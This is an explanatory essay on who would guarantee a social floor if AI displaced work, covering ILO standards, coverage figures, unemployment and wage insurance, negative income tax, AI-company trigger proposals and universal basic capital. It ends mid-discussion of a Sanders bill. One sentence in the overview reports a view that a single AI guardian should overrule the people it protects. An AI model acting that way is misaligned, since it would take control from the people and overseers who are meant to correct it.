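# Who Guarantees a Social Floor in a World Run by AI

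## What a social floor is and who guarantees it today

A social floor is the minimum of income, goods, care and legal protection that every member of a society can count on. It includes pensions, sick pay, unemployment benefit, basic health care and cash for people who have nothing else. Its guarantor is whoever must provide it when people have lost their jobs, run out of savings and cannot get help from their families. In most countries that is the state, which raises much of the money by taxing work. Advances in AI have opened a debate about this arrangement, because machines that could do most jobs would shrink the wages that states tax and increase the number of people who need help.

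### Five jobs

Guaranteeing a social floor involves five jobs: setting its level, paying for it, delivering it, hearing appeals from people who think they have received too little, and stepping in when the first guarantor fails. Germany is a useful example because it divides these jobs fairly clearly.

Suppose a bookkeeper in Leipzig, aged 35, loses a job she has held for six years. The Federal Employment Agency pays her about 60 percent of her former take-home pay for up to a year. Parliament set that rate, and insured workers and their employers fund the benefit through contributions on wages. Three months later she falls seriously ill. The agency keeps paying for six weeks. Then her health insurer, which also pays her doctors, takes over with a sickness benefit of the same amount, for up to 78 weeks in all. If either body rejects her claim, she can file an objection and then sue in a social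 court, which charges claimants no fees.

If she is still ill when the insurance runs out, and has little saved, she moves to tax-funded basic support from the job center or the municipal welfare office. Parliament sets the level of this support too, but the constitution limits its choice. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that everyone in need has a right to a minimum compatible with human dignity, and it ordered lawmakers to redo their calculations. The federal budget also backs the insurance funds, and it helped cover the Employment Agency's deficits during the pandemic.

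No single body does all five jobs, and the bookkeeper benefits because the judge who hears her appeal did not make the decision she is contesting. Anyone who proposes a new guarantor has to find someone to do each job. An investment fund that sends each citizen a dividend provides the money and perhaps delivers it. Somebody else must still decide how much is enough, hear complaints from people whose payments never came, and cope with a market crash.

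### Insurance, assistance and universal benefits

The bookkeeper's unemployment and sickness benefits are social insurance, a shared scheme that pays its members when they suffer one of the risks it covers. A 1952 convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labor standards, covers nine such risks. *ILO social security and other labour standards*, from Social Protection and Human Rights, lists all nine, including sickness, unemployment, old age and injury at work. Insurance can replace a good part of a lost wage, but people who have never paid in usually get nothing.

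The basic support she receives at the end is means-tested assistance. It comes out of general taxation and goes only to people whose income and savings fall below a set limit. It can reach people who have never worked, but they must prove their need, and their payments shrink as they begin to earn.

If she has a daughter, the state also pays child benefit, at the same monthly rate whatever the mother earns. This is a universal benefit, which everyone in a category receives regardless of their means or past contributions. It is simple to run, and eligible people are unlikely to miss out, but it costs more than a means-tested benefit because much of the money goes to families who could manage without it. A universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, extends the same principle to the whole population. A negative income tax falls between means-tested and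 universal benefits. Everyone is guaranteed a cash payment, which the tax office gradually reduces as their other income rises.

### The international standard, and how many people it reaches

The ILO's *Recommendation concerning national floors of social protection* (2012) is the nearest thing to a world standard. It calls for four guarantees: essential health care, and basic income security for children, for older people, and for people of working age who cannot earn enough because of sickness, unemployment, maternity or disability. It includes legal protection mainly to support these guarantees, through benefits fixed in law and a right of appeal.

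The text is fairly definite about the five jobs. Each country sets its own level, high enough to allow "life in dignity," and reviews it regularly in consultation with employers and unions. Each country pays out of national resources and may deliver through any mix of insurance, assistance, universal schemes, negative income tax or public employment. Appeals should be simple, rapid and free to the applicant. The fifth job is covered in the least detail. States with too little money "may seek" international support, but nobody is obliged to provide it. The document is a recommendation, so it does not bind governments as a ratified convention does. It also extends the guarantees, at a minimum, to residents and children "as defined in national laws," which gives a government some room to exclude people by how it defines those terms.

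The latest coverage figures are for 2023. In that year 52.4 percent of the world's population had at least one social protection benefit, up from 42.8 percent in 2015, according to the UN's *Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026*. About 3.8 billion people had none. The average hides enormous differences, which the ILO's *World Social Protection Report 2024–26* breaks down by the income of countries:

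| Countries | People with at least one benefit | Older people with a pension | Unemployed people with a cash benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 85.9% | 96.8% | 56.1% |
| Upper-middle-income | 71.2% | 90.4% | 17.0% |
| Lower-middle-income | 32.4% | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Low-income | 9.7% | 12.7% | 0.2% |
| World | 52.4% | 79.6% | 16.7% |

Even the headline figure overstates protection, because it counts people as covered if they receive one cash benefit of any kind or are paying into one scheme (Our World in Data, *Share covered by at least one social protection benefit*, 2026). A worker with a pension plan but no protection against losing her job therefore counts as covered. The last column, unemployment, matters most for AI because automation would raise that risk. Coverage is by far the weakest there and strongest for old age, and between 2015 and 2023 worldwide coverage of the unemployed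 rose by only 1.3 percentage points.

A shortage of money explains much of this. The ILO estimates that a basic floor in low- and middle-income countries would cost an extra $1.4 trillion a year, or 3.3 percent of their combined output. For the low-income countries alone, the extra cost is 52.3 percent of output, more than any government could raise at home. Aid from richer states fell by 23.1 percent in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, according to the UN.

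### How far the floor rests on work

National social insurance began in Germany in the 1880s as insurance for workers, and its funding and rules are still tied to employment.

Insurance contributions and payroll taxes, which help fund the social floor, are charged on wages. In the United States, personal income taxes and payroll taxes together bring in 84 percent of federal revenue, according to *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025), a paper arguing for a standby tax on company shares. The share that depends on work is somewhat lower, since personal income tax also falls on dividends, interest and capital gains. But wages make up most of the income Americans report, and payroll taxes, which provide most of the funding for Social Security pensions, fall almost entirely on wages.

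The eligibility rules matter as much. The Leipzig bookkeeper qualified for unemployment benefit because she had worked in an insured job for at least twelve of the previous thirty months. A graduate still looking for a first job would not qualify. In most US states, claimants who fall ill can lose their unemployment benefit, because they must be able and available to work. Self-employed people, farm workers, migrants and people who work through digital platforms often have no unemployment protection. In 2025, 58 percent of the world's workers held informal jobs, according to a UN report that Xinhua summarizes in *UN report urges social inclusion amid rapid global transformation* (2026). When a worker has no registered employer and no payslip, an insurance fund has little to collect from and no record on which to base a claim.

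Official policy has been to tie social protection more closely to employment. The ILO wants governments to move people off assistance and into jobs with social insurance, which protects them better and relieves public budgets. This advice is sensible as long as such jobs are available.

Transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every essential economic task without human help, would remove that condition. Korinek (2024) explains why in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*. In farming societies, land was scarce relative to people, so most people earned a bare subsistence. With industrialization, machines multiplied but each needed workers, so labor became the bottleneck and average pay in advanced countries rose about twentyfold. If machines can do everything a worker does, labor stops being a bottleneck, because firms can build more machines whenever they want more work done. No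 employer then has a reason to pay a person more than the machine would cost.

Korinek assumes that such AI will arrive and that capable robots will follow, and he describes what would happen without forecasting when. On those assumptions, total output grows faster than before, but the income goes to the owners of machines while tax offices and insurance funds still collect from wages. As the labor share (the part of national income that pays for work) falls, revenue drops while claims rise. Mills describes this as a double loss, to households and to the treasury. Eligibility rules would add a third problem, because a generation that never gets into insured work never earns the right to claim. Workers would also lose the bargaining power that helped them win these benefits.

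### What has happened to jobs so far

Little of this shows in the national totals. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions lowered the figures for the previous two months by a combined 78,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4 percent (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026), and CBS News attributed the stall to interest rates and inflation (*U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Worldwide, unemployment was 4.9 percent in 2025, a record low (UN DCO, *What Will it Take to Protect Hard-Won Gains*).

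These numbers are hard to reconcile with forecasts of rapid job loss. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI has since said that he had expected more displacement by now. Amodei's five years run to 2030, so his forecast has not failed, but jobs would have to disappear much faster than they have so far for it to come true.

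Young people seem to be having more trouble getting work in occupations exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software company. It finds that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to other occupations, after accounting for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment since late 2022 has risen more in exposed occupations, again mostly among the young. They are taking longer to find new jobs, but are not losing jobs any faster than before. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that permanent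 hires of young people have dropped more in exposed occupations, although firms that use AI heavily employ about as many people in total as other firms do.

By contrast, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. They compared June, July and August with the same months of earlier years, and recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not actively looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still showed no significant rise.

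The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who cannot get a programming job and takes one in a hospital office counts as a loss in Brynjolfsson's payroll data but does not raise the unemployment rate in Fairlie and Wu's. The number of people affected is also small relative to the whole labor market. Economists at the Richmond Fed calculate that workers in highly exposed occupations account for at most about a third of the recent fall in the rate at which unemployed Americans find work. AI is probably slowing young people's entry into some careers, but it has not caused mass unemployment. The slower entry still matters a little for the social floor, because insurance serves people badly when they start paying in late.

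### Neglect and breakdown

A society can fail its members in two ways. It can neglect some of them while its institutions still work, as when a government with a balanced budget gives nothing to platform workers or undocumented migrants. Or its institutions can break down for everyone, through war, bankruptcy or the collapse of the government, so that even someone with a perfect contribution record gets no help. In cases of neglect, people can still use courts, elections and newspapers to demand a remedy. After a breakdown these may be gone too, and help has to come from outside. AI could cause either failure. Falling revenue might lead a government to drop the people with the least influence, and a sudden enough loss of revenue might leave it unable to pay anyone.

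There are four views on who should guarantee the floor in a world run by AI. The first is to keep the welfare state but have it tax something other than wages. The second, known as universal basic capital, is to give every citizen income-producing assets in their own name, so that people live partly on income from machines. The third, more radical, is to make a single AI the guardian and let it overrule the people it protects, on the ground that it would be more competent and steadier than any government. The fourth is to divide the task among several guarantors with limited powers, so that one can step in when another fails. Supporters of these views disagree about where the money would come from and whether those in power would keep paying people whose work they no longer need. They also disagree about how much control recipients would keep over their own lives, how much of the benefits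 office AI should run, whether anyone could hold a more capable guardian to account, and who would step in if a whole state failed.

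## The case for a tax-funded welfare state

At any given time, more than half of the people in the United States have no job. Most of them are children, pensioners, students, caregivers or people too ill to work, and the country supports them, though not always well. In *Labor-saving technologies and the welfare state*, an essay for the online magazine The Argument, the welfare-policy writer Matt Bruenig (2026) concludes that AI calls for no new kind of policy.

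Bruenig reasons that market economies pay people for working or for owning things. A small minority owns most of the wealth, and many people cannot work at any given time, so a country that relied on these two sources alone would leave a large part of its population with no income. Tax-funded benefits and services fill this gap. AI may widen it by pushing people out of work, but Americans already go from a job to joblessness more than 60 million times a year. AI may even narrow pay differences, because it adds to the supply of the kind of thinking that graduates are now paid extra for. Bruenig also doubts that a few AI companies will take a huge share of national income, since they compete with one another and with free models that anyone with a powerful enough computer can run.

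AI could also weaken the usual objection to generous benefits, that they discourage work. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that the less valuable human labor becomes, the less a government needs to worry about giving people reasons to work.

Bruenig is right that governments know how to support people without jobs, but his figures are less reassuring about how to fund that support. Parents support most children, and taxes on people with jobs pay for most pensions. We can therefore infer little about a country where a tenth of people work from one where half do, unless the state can tax the owners of the machines. Competition among AI companies does not solve the funding problem either. If a bank replaces its clerks with cheap AI, the AI company earns little, but the bank's shareholders or customers get the savings and the clerks still lose their wages.

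### Insurance for lost jobs and lost pay

Unemployment insurance would need the least new law. In the United States, employers fund it through a tax on wages. A worker who loses her job through no fault of her own can file a claim if she earned enough over the previous year or so, and she must report regularly on her search for work. She typically receives about half her old wage, subject to a cap, for up to 26 weeks in most states.

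Unemployment insurance pays whoever loses a job. According to The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, a great advantage of this is that nobody has to predict whom AI will hit. About ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that nobody should train as a radiologist anymore, but radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. A government that had believed him might have spent heavily on retraining people who did not need it.

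Longer benefits also seem to do little harm. Anthropic (2026), in its *Economic Policy Framework*, cites studies finding that extended payments during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to stop people looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. But many states ran the program on old computer systems that took months to apply emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

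A reader of *Don't get fancy* objected that unemployment insurance would turn into UBI if AI took nearly every job. There would be nothing to apply for, so lawmakers would drop the six-month limit and the duty to search. Someone who had been laid off would then be paid indefinitely, while someone who had quit to try contract work, or was still in college, would get nothing. Once lawmakers dropped the layoff requirement as well, everyone would be paid. The objection is sound for a world without jobs, but if people merely need a year to find work instead of three months, insurance with a longer limit still works.

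Wage insurance helps people who find new work at lower pay. If an insurance adjuster loses a $60,000 job and takes one at $44,000, a scheme that covers half the difference would pay her $8,000 a year, which gives her a reason to accept the new job sooner. Payments are capped and usually last a couple of years. Anthropic cites US evidence that they raise employment enough to pay for themselves, through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher income tax revenue, though studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance can only work if there are still other jobs for people displaced by AI to take.

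### How a negative income tax works

Insurance payments depend on what a person used to earn. Under a negative income tax, only current income counts. Lawmakers set the guarantee and the withdrawal rate, which is how much the payment falls for each extra dollar a person earns:

payment = guarantee − (withdrawal rate × earnings)

With a guarantee of $12,000 a year and a withdrawal rate of 50 percent, someone earning $10,000 loses $5,000 of the guarantee and receives the remaining $7,000. Payments end once earnings reach $24,000, because half of that equals the whole guarantee.

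| Earnings | Payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $7,000 | $17,000 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| $24,000 | $0 | $24,000 |

People are always better off earning more, but more generous terms quickly get expensive. If lawmakers raise the guarantee to $18,000 and keep the 50 percent withdrawal rate, they have to pay people who earn up to $36,000. If they also cut the rate to 25 percent, so that people keep more of what they earn, payments continue up to $72,000, which covers most American workers. A high withdrawal rate saves money, but it leaves people with little of each extra dollar they earn, especially after they pay payroll tax and lose other benefits.

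Timing is a practical difficulty. Tax offices usually settle what people owe after the year ends, but someone who loses her job in March needs money in April. The agency therefore needs frequent earnings reports, and it has to reclaim money from people whose income rose before the report came in.

A UBI can produce the same incomes as a negative income tax. If the government gives everyone $12,000 and taxes the first $24,000 of earnings at 50 percent, a person earning $10,000 receives $12,000, pays $5,000 in tax and ends up with $17,000, as she would under the negative income tax. Anyone earning $24,000 or more pays the full $12,000 back. But far more money passes through the treasury under a UBI and the tax rates look higher, so it is probably harder to sell to voters. Its advantage is that mistakes do less harm. If the tax office is slow to record that someone has lost her job, she still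 has her $12,000 under a UBI and may have overpaid some tax, whereas under a negative income tax the delay could leave her with nothing to live on.

### Services and public jobs

Cash works less well where people's needs differ widely. A payment of $12,000 might cover a healthy person's food and part of the rent, but it would not cover treatment for cancer. Most rich countries therefore provide schooling and health care free or at low cost, and Bruenig would make child care universal as well. Some proposals for free basic services add local transport and internet access. In the United States, where many people get health insurance through an employer, losing a job can mean losing that insurance too. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes separating health care, retirement and training benefits from employers for this reason. But services give people less choice than cash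 does, since a family that needs shoes more than transport cannot exchange a bus pass for them.

The state could also offer a job at a set wage to anyone who wants one. Enrollment in such a program rises when private employers lay people off and falls when they hire again. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposes a narrower plan, a tax on AI that would pay for jobs in elder care, infrastructure and teaching. He prefers this to a UBI because he thinks most Americans want to work. In a poll that Bruenig cites, 54 percent wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17 percent favored direct income support. The Sling, a website on competition policy, prefers a federal jobs program to retraining because AI threatens so many kinds of work that nobody knows what to retrain people for.

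Public jobs cannot be the whole floor, because some people are too ill to work or are looking after somebody. Such jobs would also be harder to justify under transformative AI, because machines could do the same work for less. The state would then be paying for human company, or for the job's benefit to the worker. Anthropic favors public spending on care and community work partly because of that benefit to workers, and concedes that this is a value judgment not everyone shares.

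### Benefits that expand automatically

Any of these programs may need to grow quickly. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research finding that up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses come in the first year of a recession. Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions of unemployment benefits, and a few months of debate could take up much of that year. An automatic trigger avoids this delay by starting or enlarging a benefit when a published measure crosses a set threshold.

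OpenAI proposed such triggers in April 2026 in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The government would first make sure that existing programs, such as unemployment insurance, food aid and Social Security, could cope with heavy demand. It would then design packages of cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption from AI passes defined thresholds.

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 is more specific. It has three tiers, with the US unemployment rate as the main trigger:

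- At about 5 percent, the government prepares. It introduces wage insurance, funds training linked to particular employers, and gives tax credits to firms that move workers into new roles. It also expands investment accounts for citizens.
- At about 10 percent, unemployment insurance lasts longer, automatically and by the same rule in every state. People who have used it up receive monthly payments for basic needs, and so do new entrants who have searched for work without success. Anthropic would also support regulation to slow the pace of job losses, as long as it applied to every firm.
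- When unemployment exceeds "historical peaks," benefits gradually stop tracking old wages and move toward a common floor. UBI is among the further options that Anthropic wants to study, but it says it is not ready to advocate any of them.

Payments to new entrants would reach graduates who have never held an insured job. However, the start of the third tier is vague. US unemployment reached about 25 percent in 1933 and 14.8 percent in April 2020, and legislators would have to specify which peak counts.

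A trigger can work without another vote only if it specifies the measure, the threshold, the benefit, the end date and who may change any of these. The Extended Benefits program, which Congress created in 1970 to lengthen unemployment insurance in hard-hit states, is one example. Its standard measure is the share of insured workers claiming regular benefits. That share must reach 5 percent over 13 weeks and be at least 20 percent higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. Workers can then receive up to 13 more weeks of payments, which end for everyone in the state once the measure no longer meets the test. Congress can change these terms, and states can add an alternative test based on total unemployment.

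Two of these rules would work badly in a lasting slump caused by AI. People who exhaust their regular benefits are no longer counted, so the measure can fall while long-term unemployment grows. The comparison with earlier years ends the extension when unemployment is high but has stopped rising. Anthropic wants to reform the trigger because it can activate late and unevenly.

A government may not want to announce that a threshold has been crossed, so it matters who controls the statistics. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the US unemployment rate, hours after a weak jobs report. *Policy Analysis*, an online critique of OpenAI's paper, criticizes the company for not saying who would define the measures of displacement.

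### People who keep their jobs at lower pay

Suppose a firm employs 100 translators at $60,000 a year each. If AI replaces ten of them, those ten lose $600,000 a year between them and count toward the unemployment rate. If all 100 instead stay on to correct machine drafts for $45,000, they lose $1.5 million a year between them, but the unemployment rate does not change, so support triggered by that rate would not help them.

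The trouble could well start this way. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, expects AI to affect wages before employment. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the economy is growing by 15.4 percent a year by 2030, and people who started out in cognitive occupations earn 11.5 percent less than they would have without AI. Yet overall unemployment rises only to 11.9 percent. Anthropic does not treat this scenario as a forecast, but it means that even an economy transformed by AI might never reach the company's third tier.

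Anthropic acknowledges that people may keep jobs that get worse, and it advises governments to also watch wages, underemployment, labor force participation and the labor share. These measures would need careful handling as triggers. Average wages in the United States jumped in the spring of 2020 because so many low-paid workers had lost their jobs and dropped out of the average. A safer rule would track several measures and start paying when any one of them crossed its threshold.

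A negative income tax needs no national trigger, because each person's payment depends on her own income. In the example above, if a worker's pay fell from $20,000 to $14,000, her payment would rise from $2,000 to $5,000. The translators would get nothing, since $45,000 is well above the cutoff. Wage insurance could help them if its rules covered pay cuts within the same job. A country might reasonably want both policies, because the negative income tax protects people from poverty and wage insurance protects some of their previous living standard.

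### Google DeepMind's comparison of policies

Google DeepMind researchers Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluated eleven policies for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They considered each policy's agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. A DeepMind research paper with the same title covers 24 labor, welfare and tax measures under conditions ranging from mild disruption to a theoretical economy without human labor. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

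In decision theory, regret is the gap between how well a choice turns out and how well the best available choice would have turned out. A cautious planner who cannot tell which future is coming may pick the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The scores below are invented to show how this works:

| Policy | Score if disruption is mild | Score if almost no jobs remain | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
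| Unemployment insurance | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Negative income tax | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| UBI | 4 | 9 | 5 |

The negative income tax wins here even though it is not the best option in either future. It might also do well in a real comparison, because nobody would have to forecast which future was coming. It costs relatively little while most people earn a decent wage, and if earnings disappeared, everyone without other income would receive the full guarantee, much as they would under a UBI.

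The result is only as good as the scores. If the negative income tax scored 3 in the future without jobs, its largest regret would be 6 and UBI would win. DeepMind's paper relies on an "automated, multi-agent evaluation." In evaluations of this kind, software agents do work that a panel of experts would otherwise do. The agents may be language models that judge each policy and criticize one another's judgments, or simulated households and firms that respond to a policy in a model economy.

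Both methods have known weaknesses. Language models trained on similar text are likely to give the same opinions, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent economists. Their training text may also have biased them toward the negative income tax, which prominent economists have favored since Milton Friedman popularized it in 1962. The results of simulated economies depend heavily on the goal that researchers choose. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a separate study, compares a simulated economy with and without a UBI. Its software government sets taxes and the UBI to maximize output per person, equality or a mixture of the two, and there is no neutral way to choose among these goals. Chance also affects the results, and the study examines whether to run both policies with the same random seed, the number that determines a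 simulation's chance events, to avoid mistaking a lucky run for a good policy.

Nobody can test any method's results against an economy without human labor, because there has never been one. DeepMind's recommendation is therefore weak evidence that a negative income tax would work best in such an economy. The better argument for the policy is its arithmetic, which anyone can check.

### Benefits without tax rates

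OpenAI wants to shift taxes from labor toward capital and gains from AI, but *Policy Analysis* points out that the company proposes no corporate tax rate. Fortune (2026) reported that many readers of OpenAI's paper wondered how far to trust the company's motives, and that critics called its ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism." Anthropic lists possible sources of revenue, including higher capital gains tax, consumption taxes and levies on the use of AI, but gives no rates. The headline of Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* also said that the company had "a concept of a plan."

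OpenAI and Anthropic have each offered a partial answer. OpenAI called its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory" and asked others to improve them. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by June 9. Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share," whatever form the tax takes, and that AI companies that make transformative returns have an obligation to see that those returns are broadly shared. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic has also pledged $350 million to help work through solutions.

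A tax can have a trigger just as a benefit can, with a rate that applies only if profits or the labor share cross a set line. Waiting has some merit, since nobody knows how large the profits will be and people would rightly be suspicious of companies that wrote their own tax bills. But without a trigger, the argument over taxes would start when unemployment was already high and the AI companies had more money than ever to spend on lobbying. Nobody can hold a company to a "fair share" without a number, either. It is possible to estimate a plan's costs in advance, as Robert Litan does for his own scheme to protect workers in the Brookings Institution proposal *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Anthropic could start with its second tier, for which it has already chosen a threshold and the main benefits.

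## The case for giving people ownership of capital

A tax-funded floor depends on the state collecting money every year. If most income came from machines, the state would have to collect it from the machines' owners, who could move their companies abroad, understate their profits or lobby for lower rates. Some economists and politicians therefore propose giving people a share of the machines, so that part of the income belongs to them from the start.

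There are two main ways to give people ownership of capital. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns a pool of investments and can pay the returns to citizens or spend them on services. Under universal basic capital (UBC), citizens own the investments themselves.

### What ownership adds to a tax

In principle, a tax can provide the same income as ownership. If a company pays out $100 million in profits, a 20 percent tax on that money raises $20 million, the same amount a public fund would receive if it owned a fifth of the shares. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds that a UBI funded by a tax on capital can leave people with the same incomes as UBC. The case for ownership therefore depends on ownership being harder to evade or repeal than a tax.

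Growiec and colleagues suspect that giving people ownership of capital would be harder to evade than a tax that funds a UBI. Owners can gain from moving taxed capital abroad or misstating its value, and they have a reason to lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than their profits. Shares gain value as the companies grow, so they don't need to be adjusted to keep up.

Ownership is also harder to take away than government benefits. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court ruled that workers have no property right to future Social Security benefits, so Congress can cut those benefits by passing a law. If Congress took people's shares, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners. But ownership is not completely safe. In 2008 Argentina's government took over private pension accounts worth more than $20 billion and moved the savers into the state system. A government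 can also tax the dividends without taking the shares.

### Five degrees of control

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, arrange the main proposals by how much control they give ordinary people over capital:

| Arrangement | Who holds legal title | Who votes the shares | Who receives the return | If the company moves abroad |
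|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Private owners | Private owners, who give some away | Gifts still depend on the owners' goodwill |
| UBI | Private owners | Private owners | Private owners, after taxes that fund the UBI | The state may lose the tax |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | The state | The state, for payments or services | The state keeps its shares and dividends |
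| UBC | Each citizen | Each citizen, if the shares carry votes | Each citizen | Citizens keep their shares and dividends |
| UBC with off switches | Each citizen | Each citizen, who can also stop the machines | Each citizen | Citizens keep title, and the switches help only if they still work |

Philanthropy would last only as long as the rich honored their agreement to give, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. Under a UBI, citizens influence companies only by electing the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund also lets the state influence companies as a shareholder. Under UBC, citizens receive their dividends directly rather than through the state.

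Universal basic capital does not always give people more say over companies than a fund does. A fund with a tenth of a company's shares can get the attention of the company's managers, but millions of people with a few shares each may not bother to vote. What owners can do with foreign shares also depends on the law in that country. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Norway's sovereign wealth fund decided to sell its Russian shares but could not, and it wrote off most of their value.

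The off switches are meant mainly to show where the principle leads. Each citizen would own particular equipment or buildings, fitted with a device that let her redirect, shut down or even destroy them. Workers can stop production today by striking, and the switches would preserve that power after employers no longer needed workers. A citizen who stopped her machines would lose her income, just as a striker loses her wages, so most people would probably use the switch sparingly. But a hacker might use the switches to black out a city, a gang might force people to use theirs, and whoever serviced the machines could quietly disconnect the switches. A milder version, which Trammell and Ho also mention, would let minority shareholders veto certain changes in company policy.

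### Insurance against an unknown future

Nobody knows when, or whether, AI will replace most human work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that widely held shares insure people against both uncertainties. If AI stalls, the shares earn modest returns, but people still have their wages, which the state can tax. If AI transforms the economy, wages shrink while the shares probably rise. Existing taxes would capture little of that gain because they fall lightly on capital.

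Suppose a government buys $1,000 of shares for each citizen, and ten years later they are worth $1,500 if AI has stalled or $10,000 if it has taken over most work. In the second case, a government that had waited would have to pay $10,000 for the same shares just as its revenue from taxes on wages was falling, which is the reason to buy early. But buying early means finding the $1,000 per citizen now, by taxing, borrowing or cutting other spending. If investors already expect AI to succeed, today's share prices will reflect that, and the gain will be smaller.

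The government also has to buy the right shares. The biggest winners may be private companies that ordinary investors cannot buy into, or companies that do not exist yet. If competition keeps AI cheap, as Bruenig expects, AI companies may earn little. A fund that held shares only in today's leading AI companies could miss most of the gains.

### Shares that nobody can sell

In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Prices were soaring, and many people who needed money sold their vouchers cheaply. A few businessmen later acquired some of the most valuable companies through rigged auctions. Universal basic capital (UBC) would create a similar temptation to sell, because someone who has just lost her job needs money for rent more than she needs dividends decades from now.

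Growiec and colleagues want UBC holdings to be impossible to transfer or accumulate. Otherwise a few people would buy up everyone else's, and UBC would no longer do much to reduce inequality. A ban on selling also requires a ban on using the shares as security for a loan, because owners could otherwise sell them in effect by borrowing against them and not repaying.

Bans on selling shares can last for decades. In 1971 Congress gave Alaska Natives shares in new corporations that owned land and money, and it barred them from selling the shares for twenty years. It later extended the ban until a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. But the original shares went only to people alive in 1971, which left out children born later, though some corporations have since voted to include them. The economist John Roemer addressed this problem in a 1994 plan for a market economy under public ownership.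 The state would give every young adult an equal number of coupons, which she could exchange for shares in investment funds but never for cash. When she died, her holdings would return to the state, which would give coupons to the next generation.

These rules would restrict people's freedom a good deal. A woman with $100,000 in basic capital could not sell it to buy a house, start a business or pay for an operation, even if she was unlikely to live long enough to collect the dividends. Her capital would be more like a pension than ordinary property. A UBI might need a similar rule, though. Trammell and Ho note that a government could limit borrowing against future payments, as US law already does for Social Security. A government could also soften the ban on selling capital by letting people withdraw a small part of it once or twice in their lives, but those who did would have less income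 afterward.

### How Norway limits withdrawals

A government that owns a fund faces the same temptation, especially before an election. Norway has handled it better than most. Its central bank manages a fund that invests the state's oil and gas revenue, and the government can withdraw money only through the national budget, which parliament must approve. Under a guideline from 2001, governments should on average spend no more from the fund than its expected return after inflation. The official estimate of that return was 4 percent a year until 2017 and has been 3 percent since.

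If a fund of 20 trillion kroner, roughly the size of Norway's in 2025, earns 3 percent a year after inflation, it can provide about 600 billion kroner a year and keep its purchasing power forever. A government that took out 5 percent a year at that return would lose half the fund's real value within 35 years. Norway spends the money through its ordinary budget, mostly on public services, while Alaska's fund pays cash to residents.

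The guideline is not a law and holds mainly because the large parties support it. Governments may spend more in a bad year, as Norway's did during the pandemic. The fund must also invest only outside Norway, so a slump at home does not shrink it when Norwegians need it. It generally may not own more than 10 percent of the voting shares in any listed company, which keeps it from running the businesses it invests in.

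### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the United States to own much more than that. In June 2026, he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which covers companies with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI services, AI data centers, computing hardware for AI or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue new shares to the government until the government owned half of it. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

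*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his Senate office, describes this as a one-time tax. But the bill also applies to any shares a company issues later. Suppose a company worth $200 million raises $20 million from new investors. It must give the fund as many new shares as it sells, so the fund still owns half of the company, which is now worth $220 million. The fund's stake has grown by $10 million, half of the new investment, although it paid nothing.

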